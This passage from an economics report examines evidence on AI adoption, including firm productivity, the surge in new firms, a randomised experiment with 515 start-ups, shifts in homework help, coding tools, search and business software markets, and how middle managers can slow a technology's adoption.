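The studies of factories and of listed companies both found that adopters grew without an early rise in productivity. A firm that doubles both its sales and its staff, for example, has grown without becoming more productive. The studies differ on which firms gained most, partly because they sampled different kinds of firms. Few listed companies are young, so a study of them can show that larger ones gained more but not whether newcomers would have gained more still.

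All these researchers had to infer AI's effects from firms' own choices because they could not assign it to firms at random, as was done in an experiment with 515 start-ups.

### Generative AI since 2022

Most of this evidence predates the wide use of generative AI, and few results for whole firms have appeared since. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) separates deep adoption, in which AI carries out tasks within a company's business processes, from giving employees a stand-alone tool. Deep adoption among these large American companies rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, and two-thirds of the 2025 adopters were technology companies. The researchers found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, but with so few deep adopters, they could easily have missed a modest gain.

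A survey of 734 executives suggests a reason for the weak results. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly consisting of subscriptions. The productivity gains executives reported came mainly from innovation and meeting demand better, and the researchers think the extra revenue from these is still to come. A company that only pays for subscriptions has not reorganised much, so it may avoid the factories' deep early losses but also miss the later gains.

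Experiments inside a single firm give clearer results. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran randomised trials with millions of users at a large online retailer. Generative AI raised sales by up to 16.3% in some uses and had no detectable effect in others, depending on how much it added to what the retailer already did. The four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 a year per consumer.

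An established retailer can evidently profit from generative AI without a long fall in productivity first. Its size probably helped it find out which uses worked. If 3% of a shop's visitors normally buy something, the shop needs about 200,000 visitors in each half of a trial to reliably detect a 5% rise in that rate. A small shop could copy the successful uses but not easily discover them. The trials do not show whether the retailer gained on its rivals, because customers may have moved some of their spending from other shops, and those shops can adopt AI too.

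Large firms' lead in adopting AI does not simply reflect their industries; *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) found this for advanced digital technologies in 15 OECD countries. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) warns that gaps between firms could widen if large firms and those rich in intangible assets, such as software and know-how, adopt first and fit AI into their work better. The study has not yet linked its records of firms' ChatGPT use to what the firms produce.

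## Is AI helping new firms to start and to succeed?

Researchers who compare firms before and after they adopt AI learn little about start-ups, because a new firm has no earlier record. People who say AI helps newcomers may mean that more firms are starting, that the new firms are good, or that they are taking customers from established firms. A rise in the number of firms supports only the first claim, though people often cite it for all three.

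### More firms are starting

Duprey (2026), in *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month*, reported in November that almost none of these American founders planned to hire anyone. An application is a request for a tax number, which even a sole trader may want in order to open a business bank account. The Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026) projected that February's applications would lead to 28,994 businesses with a payroll within a year. If February's total was also about 500,000, about one application in 17 would lead to such a business.

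Solo founders account for much of the growth. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) describes Nasdaq research that found applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20% since early 2025 and linked the rise to generative AI and coding tools. But applications had already surged during the pandemic, so the totals cannot show how much of the later growth AI caused. Economists have therefore compared places or industries where AI is more useful with those where it is less useful.

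The largest such study, *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025), examined records of 12.8 million companies that registered in China between 2021 and 2024, leaving out self-employed households. It divided the country into hexagons of about 5 square kilometres and counted the AI patents that people in each one filed from 2010 to 2019. About 6% of the hexagons had at least one, which suggested that more people there knew how to use AI than elsewhere. ChatGPT was not officially available in mainland China, but people reached it through foreign accounts, and Chinese companies soon released their own versions.

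The researchers compared how company registrations changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in hexagons with and without AI patents in the same city. This controls for anything that affected the whole city equally, such as a recession. Hexagons with AI patents gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. Over 10,183 hexagons and eight quarters, that adds up to 410,000 additional firms, or 6.0% of all the firms that started in China in that period.

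The 6.0% is a rough estimate. It is too low if AI also helped founders in hexagons without patents, and too high if some founders would otherwise have started their firms in a nearby neighbourhood. It also depends on a few very busy hexagons. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme values, the gain fell to between 2.5 and 3.7 firms per quarter. A gain of 2.5 would halve the national share to 3%.

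Hexagons with AI patents are mostly in big cities, where a national upturn adds more firms than in a quiet suburb. To check for this, Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison using patents unrelated to AI, and the effect largely vanished. Those patents also tend to be in busy, innovative districts, so being in a busy district probably explains little of the result on its own.

All the growth came from small firms, defined as those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Hexagons with AI patents gained nearly eight more small firms per quarter than the others, while their number of new large firms fell. Cai and colleagues conclude that AI has reduced the size a firm needs to be viable, as the theory of entry costs predicts. However, registered capital is only what the owners promise to pay in. In December 2023 China revised its company law to make owners pay it within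 five years, which gave founders everywhere a reason to promise less. The shift to small firms began before then, so the law cannot explain all of it.

The evidence that AI replaces a co-founder is weaker. New firms in hexagons with AI patents had 0.8% fewer executives, or one fewer executive for every 62 firms. The share of founders who had started another firm in the previous three years fell by only 0.4 percentage points, from 27.5%, though the drop was larger among small firms. Firm creation grew most in retail and business services, and grew far more among firms that use AI than among those that build it.

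American researchers have found growth too. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked industries by their exposure to AI, measured by how often people asked Anthropic's Claude to do the kinds of tasks that workers in each industry perform. After generative AI spread, business applications grew 3.8% more in the more exposed half of industries than in the other half, and the number of new firms in a commercial directory grew about 20% more. The queries date from December 2024, so a boom in software start-ups could have pushed software up the ranking. But two older measures of exposure, which don't depend on Claude's users, rank industries similarly.

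*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counts start-ups of the kind that seek venture capital. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes another study, by Marchesi and Tang.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Growth in new firms |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Chinese neighbourhoods with and without AI patents | Extra firms equal to 6.0% of national entry |
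| Bena and colleagues | More and less exposed American industries | 3.8% more applications, about 20% more firms |
| Marchesi and Tang | Industries where AI helps more or less with starting a firm | Over 10% more firms |
| Gupta and colleagues | More and less exposed American markets | 6% more start-ups |

In all four studies, firm creation rose most where AI was most useful, though the size of the rise depends heavily on what counts as a firm.

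It is less clear whether the new firms have created jobs. Bena and colleagues found that employment in firms up to a year old grew 7.4% more in industries exposed to AI, even though the new firms were smaller. Esposito and Zhang found no extra job gains at new workplaces in exposed industries up to early 2026, but those workplaces include new branches of old companies, which could hide growth at start-ups.

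### How good the new firms are

The Chinese registration records describe firms only on the day they start. Chen, who commented on the study, asked for evidence on survival, sales and funding, and wondered whether the surge was "just a gold rush for low-hanging fruits".

Kim, Kang and Song (2026), in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, analysed 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people post new digital products for users to vote on. Launches rose 40%, from 29,326 in 2022 to 41,169 in 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches. The solo share rose most in fields where teams had been the norm, such as financial technology.

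Many of these launches were probably brief experiments. The share of solo products whose makers posted no update on Product Hunt within a year rose from 95.1% to 97%. But this share is a weak measure of commitment, because it was already very high before ChatGPT and a product can do well without its maker ever returning to the site. The researchers estimate that the increase amounts to about 215 extra one-off launches a year, which is small compared with tens of thousands of launches.

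Their stronger evidence comes from the site's daily rankings. Teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points after ChatGPT's release, but their share of the top ten rose from 50% to 53%. The gains went mainly to teams of more than three people. Kim, Kang and Song suggest that AI can supply standard skills, but the best products still need the experience and judgment of several people.

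The top ten has ten places however good the products are. Average daily launches rose from about 80 in 2022 to 113 in 2023, so the average launch's chance of a place fell from 12% to 9% even if its quality was unchanged. The rankings therefore show that teams did better than solo founders, but not that new products became worse. A large team may also have more friends to vote for it, although the site tries to count only genuine engagement. Solo founders still took 47% of the top places.

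Investor-backed start-ups seem to be doing better. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 American start-ups founded between 2018 and 2021 and estimated how much of each one's work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, a start-up where AI could do every task would have cut its staff by 8% compared with one where it could do none. The average start-up had 11 workers, and AI could do an estimated 31% of its tasks, so the implied cut is about a quarter of one job.

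The more exposed start-ups also grew more. They were 20% more likely to be in the top quarter for sales and 21% more likely to receive venture capital, and they added 64% more code on the software site GitHub. The code is the weakest evidence of growth, because AI makes code easy to produce whether or not anyone needs it. Sales are the most convincing, but the researchers could match only 45% of the start-ups to sales records.

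The working paper *AI-Native Firms* finds that American start-ups built around AI have 25% fewer employees than others of the same industry and age, yet investors value them about as highly. That implies more value per employee, but valuations depend on investors' forecasts, which may be too optimistic about AI. Marchesi and Tang found that new firms in industries suited to AI were more likely to survive and grow. These results are more encouraging than those from Product Hunt, probably in part because registering a firm, hiring or raising money is harder than launching a product, which screens out some weaker ventures.

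### The experiment with 515 start-ups

Better founders may choose the fields where AI is most useful, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) avoids this problem by randomly dividing 515 high-growth start-ups into two groups.

Both groups of start-ups received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The treated start-ups also studied cases of AI-native companies that had reorganised their workflows, teams and business models around AI, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

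The treated start-ups found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside capital was 39.5% lower, and their demand for labour was unchanged. One start-up built a chain of AI tools that sorted work, checked it against the rules and priced bids. It hired no technical staff and went from no revenue to $40,000 and four customers during the ten-week programme.

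Kim, Kim and Koning use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of finding where and how AI creates value in a firm. Suppose a start-up can write ten bids a week but can check only four of them against the customer's rules. Its founder uses AI to write bids twice as fast, because AI is known for writing, and the firm still submits four a week. If AI did the checking instead, the firm could submit ten. The founder already has the tool and needs only to notice that checking is limiting the number of bids.

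The gains were largest among the start-ups at the 90th percentile and above, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical founder can expect. For example, if nine start-ups earn $2,000 each and a tenth earns $22,000, their total revenue is $40,000. If the tenth earns $58,000 instead and the other nine gain nothing, the total rises to $76,000, or 1.9 times as much. Averages like this also depend on a few firms, so a repeat of the experiment could easily produce a much higher or lower figure.

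The control group also had AI, so the experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning measures the value of learning where to use it rather than of having it, although they describe their results as causal evidence that AI improves firms' performance. Some of the benefit may have had little to do with AI, since founders who study successful companies may also pick up a better business model or more ambition. The founders had also joined a programme for fast-growing start-ups, so they were probably keener to change than most founders.

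No established firm took part, so the experiment cannot show whether the same case studies would help newcomers more than incumbents. An established insurer could apply each use to a million policies, but it would have to reorganize far more work than a founder with four employees. The experiment suggests that this knowledge is easy to pass on. If a founder can learn in ten weeks where AI is useful, a consultant can teach an insurer the same thing, so any advantage newcomers gain may not last.

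### How much founders delegate to AI

Founders who know what AI can do may still not want to delegate work to it. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a June 2026 working paper by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, who surveyed 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. The firms had 16 employees on average, and two-thirds sold products or services that included generative AI.

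The researchers asked founders who used AI how many more employees they would need to do the same work without it. The average answer was 55% more, or about nine people for a firm of 16. The median was only 17%, or about three people, and the most common answer was none. Founders who had deliberately built AI into their workflows gave an average of 91%, compared with 24% where employees used it informally. These are guesses about a situation the founders have not experienced, and enthusiasts are likely both to build AI into the work and to overestimate how much labor it saves.

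Colaiacovo and Koning also asked founders how likely they were to hand customer service to a person, to AI, or to a person working with AI. The average likelihood was 74% for a person with AI, 42% for a person alone and 39% for AI alone. The researchers then randomly assigned each founder to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. The optimistic version raised founders' estimates of what AI could do by about five percentage points and their willingness to use AI alone by about four.

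Founders with similar views of AI's ability still differed widely in how much they would delegate to it. Some may have worried about angry customers or who would be responsible for a mistake. Founders don't have a department to protect or a boss to please, so reluctance to let AI work alone is not limited to managers in large firms.

### Business taken from established firms

A new firm may compete with established firms, supply them, or do neither. Among the AI-native start-ups that Bena and colleagues classified, 57% applied AI to a particular industry or kind of work. Such a start-up might sell insurers software for estimating car damage, which would add to the count of new firms while making the insurers stronger. Another might give cheap tax advice to people who never had an adviser, and so take no customers from accountants. Cai and colleagues call generative AI a "pro-competitive force",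 but they counted registrations and did not measure market shares, so they cannot tell these cases apart.

Most newcomers are also tiny. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, and such businesses averaged $57,600 in sales in 2023, according to Esposito and Zhang. If the additional businesses sold that much on average, and took all of it from established firms, those firms would lose about $90 billion, or about a seventh of Amazon's 2024 sales. The true figure is probably far smaller, since many of the new businesses are part-time and some have hardly begun to sell.

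Small new firms can still come to employ many people between them over time. Esposito and Zhang calculate that by 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42% of American payroll workers. But new firms always replace some old ones, and it is hard to say how much computers added to this. In the industries most exposed to automation, established firms lost ground in the early 1980s, though the estimated later gains of newcomers are smaller than their margin of error.

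No comparable loss has appeared with AI so far. Between late 2022 and early 2026, American workplaces that were open before ChatGPT lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment, no faster than in the three years before. Those in industries more exposed to AI lost slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Employment is a poor measure of whether established firms are losing business to new ones, though. An insurer could halve its claims staff and keep every customer, and an AI-native rival could take thousands of its customers while hiring almost nobody.

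Newcomers can use AI to beat established firms only if they know how to use it better. The start-ups in the experiment were young, growing fast and had the latest models, yet they missed many uses until someone showed them what other firms had done. An established insurer may therefore have more time than one would guess from the number of new firms, because most of its potential rivals are also still working out how to use AI.

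## In which markets has AI changed who wins?

Company accounts sometimes show whether customers have left established firms, which counts of new firms cannot. In homework help, the leading company has lost most of its sales because of AI. In coding tools, a newer product has overtaken the pioneer. The leaders in web search and business software are still growing, though both companies' shares fell sharply after their latest results. A fall in share price means investors expect lower profits, and it can happen even if no customers have left.

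### Homework help

The American company Chegg sells students worked solutions to textbook problems for a monthly subscription. In 2022 its revenue was $767 million. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, solved many of the same problems for free, as well as problems that appeared in no textbook.

Chegg's investors reacted to AI before most of its customers did. On 2 May 2023 its shares lost almost half their value after its chief executive said that ChatGPT was slowing new sign-ups, although revenue had fallen only 7% in the most recent quarter at that time. Investors were right to expect a larger decline. EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reports that revenue fell 40% in the third quarter of 2026, to $46.5 million, as weaker traffic to Chegg's site cut into subscriptions. That is about 72% less than the $165 million it earned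 in the same quarter of 2022.

StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) gives a fall of 50.7% for the second quarter. A smaller fall later in the year would not necessarily mean that the decline is easing, because Chegg's sales had already dropped by about a quarter between the second and third quarters of 2025, so later sales are compared with a lower base. The forecast in the EconoTimes headline is a worse sign, because Chegg now expects the last three months of the year, its best quarter in 2022, to be its weakest.

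Chegg adopted AI quickly. In April 2023 it announced a study assistant built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but students could go to OpenAI directly. Chegg has since cut most of its costs, and *Chegg Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (Bannon, 2026) describes its plan for a broader platform to make students more employable. In the second quarter of 2026, its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs were 17% of revenue, but after all operating costs it lost about 6 cents on each dollar of sales. Its shares closed at $1.01 on 30 June, according to FinancialContent's *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:CHGG) Stock Quote* (2026), compared with about $25 at the end of 2022.

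Chegg probably lost some of its business to Google, another established firm. Many students used to find Chegg through Google search, which now puts an AI summary above the results. Chegg sued Google in February 2025, arguing that the summaries kept students from clicking through to its site. Chegg's sales figures don't show how many students moved to ChatGPT and how many read Google's summary and went no further.

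### Coding tools

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, went on sale in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Microsoft owns GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code, so Copilot had the best distribution in the industry. By autumn 2023, Copilot had over 1 million paid users and 37,000 organisations as customers.

The newcomers first offered a better editor, the program in which people write code. Cursor, from a start-up founded in 2022, built AI into the whole editor. Anthropic and OpenAI then offered a different kind of product, the agents Claude Code and Codex. A programmer describes a task, and the agent edits the files, runs the tests and corrects its own errors.

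JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a survey of over 15,000 professional developers, who could name more than one tool they used at work. The January figure for Copilot comes from the blogger baeseokjae's summary of an earlier JetBrains survey.

| Tool | Maker | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | 29% | 21% |
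| Codex | OpenAI | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | Anysphere | 18% | 12% |

JetBrains sells coding tools, and the two surveys use different methods, so a gap of a few points means little. The change in the lead is much larger. Amplifying (2026) found a similar pattern in code. In August it examined the 600 most recent public pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub. About 21% carried a visible mark from an AI agent, and 18% carried Claude Code's. The count misses tools that leave no mark, so it may exaggerate Claude Code's lead.

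Copilot looks much healthier in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that Copilot had 50 million users and that its revenue had grown over 60% in one quarter, after GitHub began charging by usage. The user count presumably includes many people on the free version, since the newsletter writer tensorboyofficial put paid subscribers at 4.7 million early in the year. Copilot's revenue can still grow while its share shrinks. If its share fell from 29 developers in a hundred to 21, but each paid $30 a month instead of $10, monthly revenue from those hundred developers would rise from $290 to $630.

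Microsoft also earns money when its rivals do well. Its cloud customers can rent Anthropic's models, Copilot offers them too, and in the same quarter Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its investment in Anthropic. Every major coding agent runs on GitHub, according to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and an agent now takes part in one in three pull requests there. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports that agents' use of paid credits on GitHub more than doubled in the next quarter. Microsoft now presents Copilot as a way for customers to avoid depending on any one model. It has lost the lead in the coding tool that programmers open first, but the company as a whole has hardly suffered.

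Copilot held its position better where employers choose the software. In January, 40% of developers at companies with 5,000 or more employees used it, compared with 29% overall. Large firms already had contracts with Microsoft and had approved its products, while an individual programmer can install a rival tool in minutes.

Cursor's decline shows that newcomers can lose ground quickly. It reached $2 billion in annualised revenue by February, according to tensorboyofficial, but its share of developers then fell by a third within months. In China, its share dropped from 28% to 16%. Cursor had relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which by then both sold competing products.

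### Web search

A federal judge found in an antitrust case that Google handled about 90% of general web searches in the United States in 2020. Its search business took in $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022. Chatbots then offered people direct answers they could discuss, instead of a page of links.

Google responded by adding AI to the search page that people already used, first with AI summaries in ordinary results and then with AI Mode, which lets people search by conversation. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, reports that Google's separate chatbot, Gemini, has reached 1 billion users. Search revenue was $63.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 60% more than four years earlier, and the number of searches grew faster than at any time in the past five years.

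Google's search revenue growth has slowed. It was 17% and still accelerating at the end of 2025 (Pichai, *Q4 earnings call*), 17% again in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*), and 12% in the third. Executives said one cause was AI Mode, which earns less per search than the ordinary results page.

Google charges advertisers when people click on their ads, and a conversation has less room for ads than a page of results. Suppose a search company handles 100 searches that earn 10 cents each, or $10 in all. A year later it handles 120, but 30 of them are conversations that earn 4 cents each. Searches have grown 20%, but revenue has grown only 2%, to $10.20. This is a mild form of the replacement effect, and Google accepts it because a user who leaves for ChatGPT brings in no revenue.

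The gap in monetization between AI Mode and traditional search may close. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*, reports that searches in AI Mode are about three times as long as ordinary ones, which should give advertisers more information about what a person wants. Google has begun to place ads inside longer conversations. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, considers all but one of the causes Google gives for the slowdown in search revenue to be temporary.

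Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12.6% on 29 October, the day after these results, erasing nearly $500 billion of market value. If search had kept growing at 17%, it would have earned about $2.8 billion more in the quarter, or $11 billion in a year. The drop in value was more than 40 times that annual amount. Investors had other reasons to sell: Alphabet's total revenue was slightly below forecasts, and it plans to spend much more on data centres in 2027. Even so, most of the fall must reflect fears about future years.

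Google could still be losing share to chatbots while its own searches increase, if people's questions to ChatGPT are increasing faster. Alphabet's accounts would show only the increase at Google, but they do show that the company has become less dependent on search. Its cloud business, which rents computing and AI models to other firms, grew 103% to $30.7 billion, and advertising fell from 72% of revenue to about 64% in a year.

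### Business software

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep customer records and track sales. It charges mostly per seat, meaning for each employee with an account. Its revenue was $7.8 billion in the quarter ending October 2022.

AI agents threaten software companies that charge per account, because agents can read the records, write to customers and update the database, so fewer employees need accounts. A customer with accounts for 100 salespeople at $150 a month each pays $180,000 a year. If agents take over the work of 40 of them, the software company loses $72,000 a year unless it can charge for the agents. In early February 2026, shares in software companies fell sharply after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude agent carry out legal, sales and finance tasks. No software company had yet reported losing customers to these add-ons.

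Salesforce's sales have held up since. Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the quarter to October, up 13%. Growth was about 8% without the $470 million from Informatica, a data company Salesforce had bought. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, reports that the shares plunged because the company forecast growth of 8% to 10%. But Salesforce completed the purchase in November 2025, so Informatica will soon be in the figures for both years. On that basis, the forecast implies little or no slowdown.

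Salesforce's contracts are an earlier signal of demand than its sales. Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13% 上调全年营收指引中值* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing, puts contracted revenue due within a year at $33.6 billion, up 14%, and all contracted revenue at $65.3 billion, up 10%. This implies that contracted revenue due after the first year grew only about 6%, even with Informatica's contracts included. Customers may be avoiding long commitments until they know what AI agents can do, though they may also have other reasons, such as tighter budgets.

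Salesforce now sells its own AI agents, called Agentforce. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that Salesforce's AI handled 7.2 billion tasks in the quarter, and that Agentforce and a related data product had reached about $3.9 billion in yearly revenue. That is roughly a twelfth of the revenue Salesforce expects this year. Some of it may replace spending on seats, but the company's totals don't show how much.

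Microsoft's figures are the better test of whether AI is shrinking the number of seats, because office workers in every industry use its programs. In July it had 6% more paid business seats for Microsoft 365, its office software, than a year earlier, with the growth coming mainly from smaller businesses and frontline workers. It also had over 30 million paid seats for its add-on AI assistant. Even so, Microsoft has begun adding usage charges, which would protect its income if customers later employed fewer people.

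### Model developers and failed start-ups

The largest new competitors are the companies that build AI models. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). That increase exceeds Salesforce's quarterly revenue.

Anthropic cannot have taken all of this from established software companies, which are still growing. Many of them are its customers. When Cursor or Microsoft pays for Claude and charges its own users more, the same dollar counts as revenue for both companies. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. Its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to 47%.

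Model developers also face more competition than their size suggests. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and the eight include both large technology companies and newer AI specialists. The OECD adds that exclusive partnerships and default settings could still narrow a firm's choice of supplier. It also notes that agents use far more tokens per task, so a firm's AI bill can rise while the price of each token falls.

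Start-ups without their own strong position have done less well, and Character.AI is the best-known failure. Two former Google researchers founded the company, whose users talk to invented characters, in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. It was once worth over $1 billion, and in 2024 Google hired the founders back and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Character.AI then faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

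Character.AI had users and a product that Google had been unwilling to offer. But it had lost its founders by the end of 2024, and it could not easily sell its records. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company later said the buyer would receive user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18. Conversation records can therefore be a liability as well as an asset, especially for a company without a reputation that reassures regulators.

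Google's deal with Character.AI is one of several in which a large firm hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. In such deals the large firm pays mainly for the people rather than the code. Microsoft made a similar deal with the chatbot maker Inflection in 2024. In July 2025 Google reportedly paid about $2.4 billion for a licence from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of Windsurf.

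### Why the outcomes differ

Three factors distinguish fairly well between markets where AI has changed who wins and those where it hasn't: who controls what customers see first, whether AI undercuts the old source of income, and how easily customers can leave.

| Established product | Who controls what customers see first | Conflict with old income | Ease of leaving | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
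| Chegg | Largely Google | Severe, as AI gives away what Chegg sells | Easy, with a monthly subscription | Sales down about 72% since 2022 |
| GitHub Copilot | Employers in large firms, programmers elsewhere | Slight, once GitHub charged by usage | Easy | Lost the lead in use, but revenue is growing |
| Google Search | Largely Google | Moderate, as AI answers earn less | Easy | Revenue up about 60% since 2022, but growth is slowing |
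| Salesforce | Salesforce, for staff who already use it | Possible, if customers need fewer seats | Hard, because of contracts and stored records | Revenue up about 48% since 2022, partly from acquisitions |

Google's users can easily switch to a chatbot, but that has not ruined the company. It is the default search engine on most phones and pays partners to send it traffic. Those payments and related costs came to $16.4 billion in the third quarter, about a quarter as much as it earned from search. Chegg had no such hold on students, and its product competed directly with a free one.

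Copilot fits the three conditions least well. It had good distribution and little old income to protect, yet it fell behind, most likely because the companies with the best models sold their own coding tools. Distribution matters less when users can compare products in an afternoon and one is clearly better at the task. Four cases, chosen because their outcomes differ, cannot show how much each condition matters.

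The car insurer would be vulnerable if drivers began to choose policies through an AI assistant, because the assistant would then control what customers see first. The insurer would depend on it much as Chegg depended on Google.

Slow adoption explains little of these results. Copilot was on sale before ChatGPT, and Chegg announced its AI assistant within five months of ChatGPT's release. Google is the clearest case of delay. It had built a capable chatbot by 2021 but did not offer one to the public until 2023. Its leaders worried about the company's reputation and the safety of the answers, so the hesitation seems to have come from the top. Because of the delay, Google lost the two researchers it later paid so much to bring back, but it has not yet lost the search market.

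## How can middle managers stop a technology that their superiors want?

Google's leaders held back their own chatbot and could reverse that decision whenever they chose. A delay that starts with middle managers is harder to end, because the executives who want the technology may not know that anyone is holding it up. Middle managers can rarely refuse an order outright, but they make most of the smaller decisions that an order to adopt AI leaves open, such as which claims to try first and who checks the results.

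### Four ways to hold a technology back

A middle manager's strongest advantage is knowing the work. The car insurer's head of claims knows which garages pad their bills and how often a dented bumper hides a bent frame. The executives don't, so they have to ask the head of claims whether the software's estimates are good enough. If the answer is "not yet", they can't easily check it, and it may well be true.

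Middle managers also choose which ideas executives hear about. Joseph Bower described this filter in 1970, after following investment decisions inside a large company. Executives rarely turned down the proposals that reached them, because managers further down had already dropped the ones they did not want to risk their reputations on. In 1996 he and Christensen used the same idea to explain why disk drive makers neglected smaller drives that their existing customers had rejected. Suppose the insurer's employees think of 40 uses for AI, the head of claims passes 10 of them to the executives, and the executives approve 8. The executives may think they strongly support AI because they approved 80% of the ideas they saw, but the company will try only a fifth of the ideas its employees had.

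A manager who filters proposals may not be trying to protect anything. Christensen and Donovan (2008) describe how a company's strategy also builds up from the daily priorities of middle managers, engineers, salespeople and financial staff, who seldom think of these choices as strategic. Intel, for example, started toward microprocessors when it accepted an order from Busicom, a second-tier Japanese calculator maker. A company can drift away from a technology in the same way, through small, sensible decisions.

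Once executives have approved a project, middle managers still control the time, staff and money that go into it. At an insurer, the head of claims could assign the testing to the adjusters the department can best spare and schedule the training for the winter weeks when accidents peak. Each choice would have a reasonable explanation, but together they could delay the project by a year.

Finally, a department can comply in form only, by running every claim through the software and then having an adjuster redo every estimate by hand. The insurer would record full adoption and save nothing. Executives could catch this by counting adjusters' hours, but not by counting the claims that went through the software. A careful manager would also double-check estimates in the first few months, so executives could not infer the motive from the hours alone.

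Middle managers tend to oppose a technology openly only late in the process. According to *How Middle Managers Can Distort Strategy*, a blog summary of research on managers who depart from their instructions, they typically rely first on their experience, their record and their superiors' trust. They then use the discretion their position gives them, and after that they enlist their teams and immediate superiors. They look for powerful allies only as a last resort. Most middle managers have more strategic work than they have time for, and they often take extra freedom just to cope, so a late project does not necessarily mean that the manager opposes it.

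### What a manager stands to lose

*Strategy implementation versus middle management self‐interest* (Guth and Macmillan, 1986) is the standard account of why middle managers resist. Guth and Macmillan started from expectancy theory, which holds that people work hard at a task when they believe they can do it and expect success to bring a result they want. A manager who expects to lose from a strategy's success therefore has a reason to work against it, which they call "counter effort". They found that such managers could redirect a strategy, delay it, carry it out badly or sabotage it completely. They described their evidence as strong but indirect, and it concerned company strategies in general, not new technology.

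Software that settles easy claims could reduce the pay of the insurer's head of claims in two ways. Suppose the job pays $250,000 a year, including a $50,000 bonus for keeping down the average time adjusters spend on a claim. The software would leave adjusters with the harder claims and raise that average, so the manager would lose the bonus until the company changed the target a year later. Many companies also base a manager's pay grade on the number of people in the department. If running a department half the size pays $30,000 a year less, and the manager expects to stay for five years, the total loss, including the bonus, is $200,000.

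The value of a manager's skills is harder to quantify. Any insurer would want to hire a head of claims with twenty years' experience of judging damage, but less so once every insurer has the software. Delaying adoption at one company can't prevent that, and the manager may fall behind others who have learned to run an automated department. Protecting the value of their skills is therefore a weaker reason for managers to resist than it first seems, except for those close to retirement, who only have to delay the change for a few years.

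These losses, and the motive to resist that they create, come from how the company measures and rewards its managers. A manager whose bonus depended on lowering the department's total cost would gain from the same project. Companies usually chose their measures before the technology existed.

The losses are also small compared with the gain. Halving the cost of claims would save the insurer $50 million a year. If ten regional heads of claims each lost $200,000, the insurer could compensate them all with a one-time $2 million. If companies did this routinely, self-interest would seldom stop a good technology. Economists have studied soccer-ball factories in Pakistan to learn why companies don't do this.

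### The soccer-ball experiment

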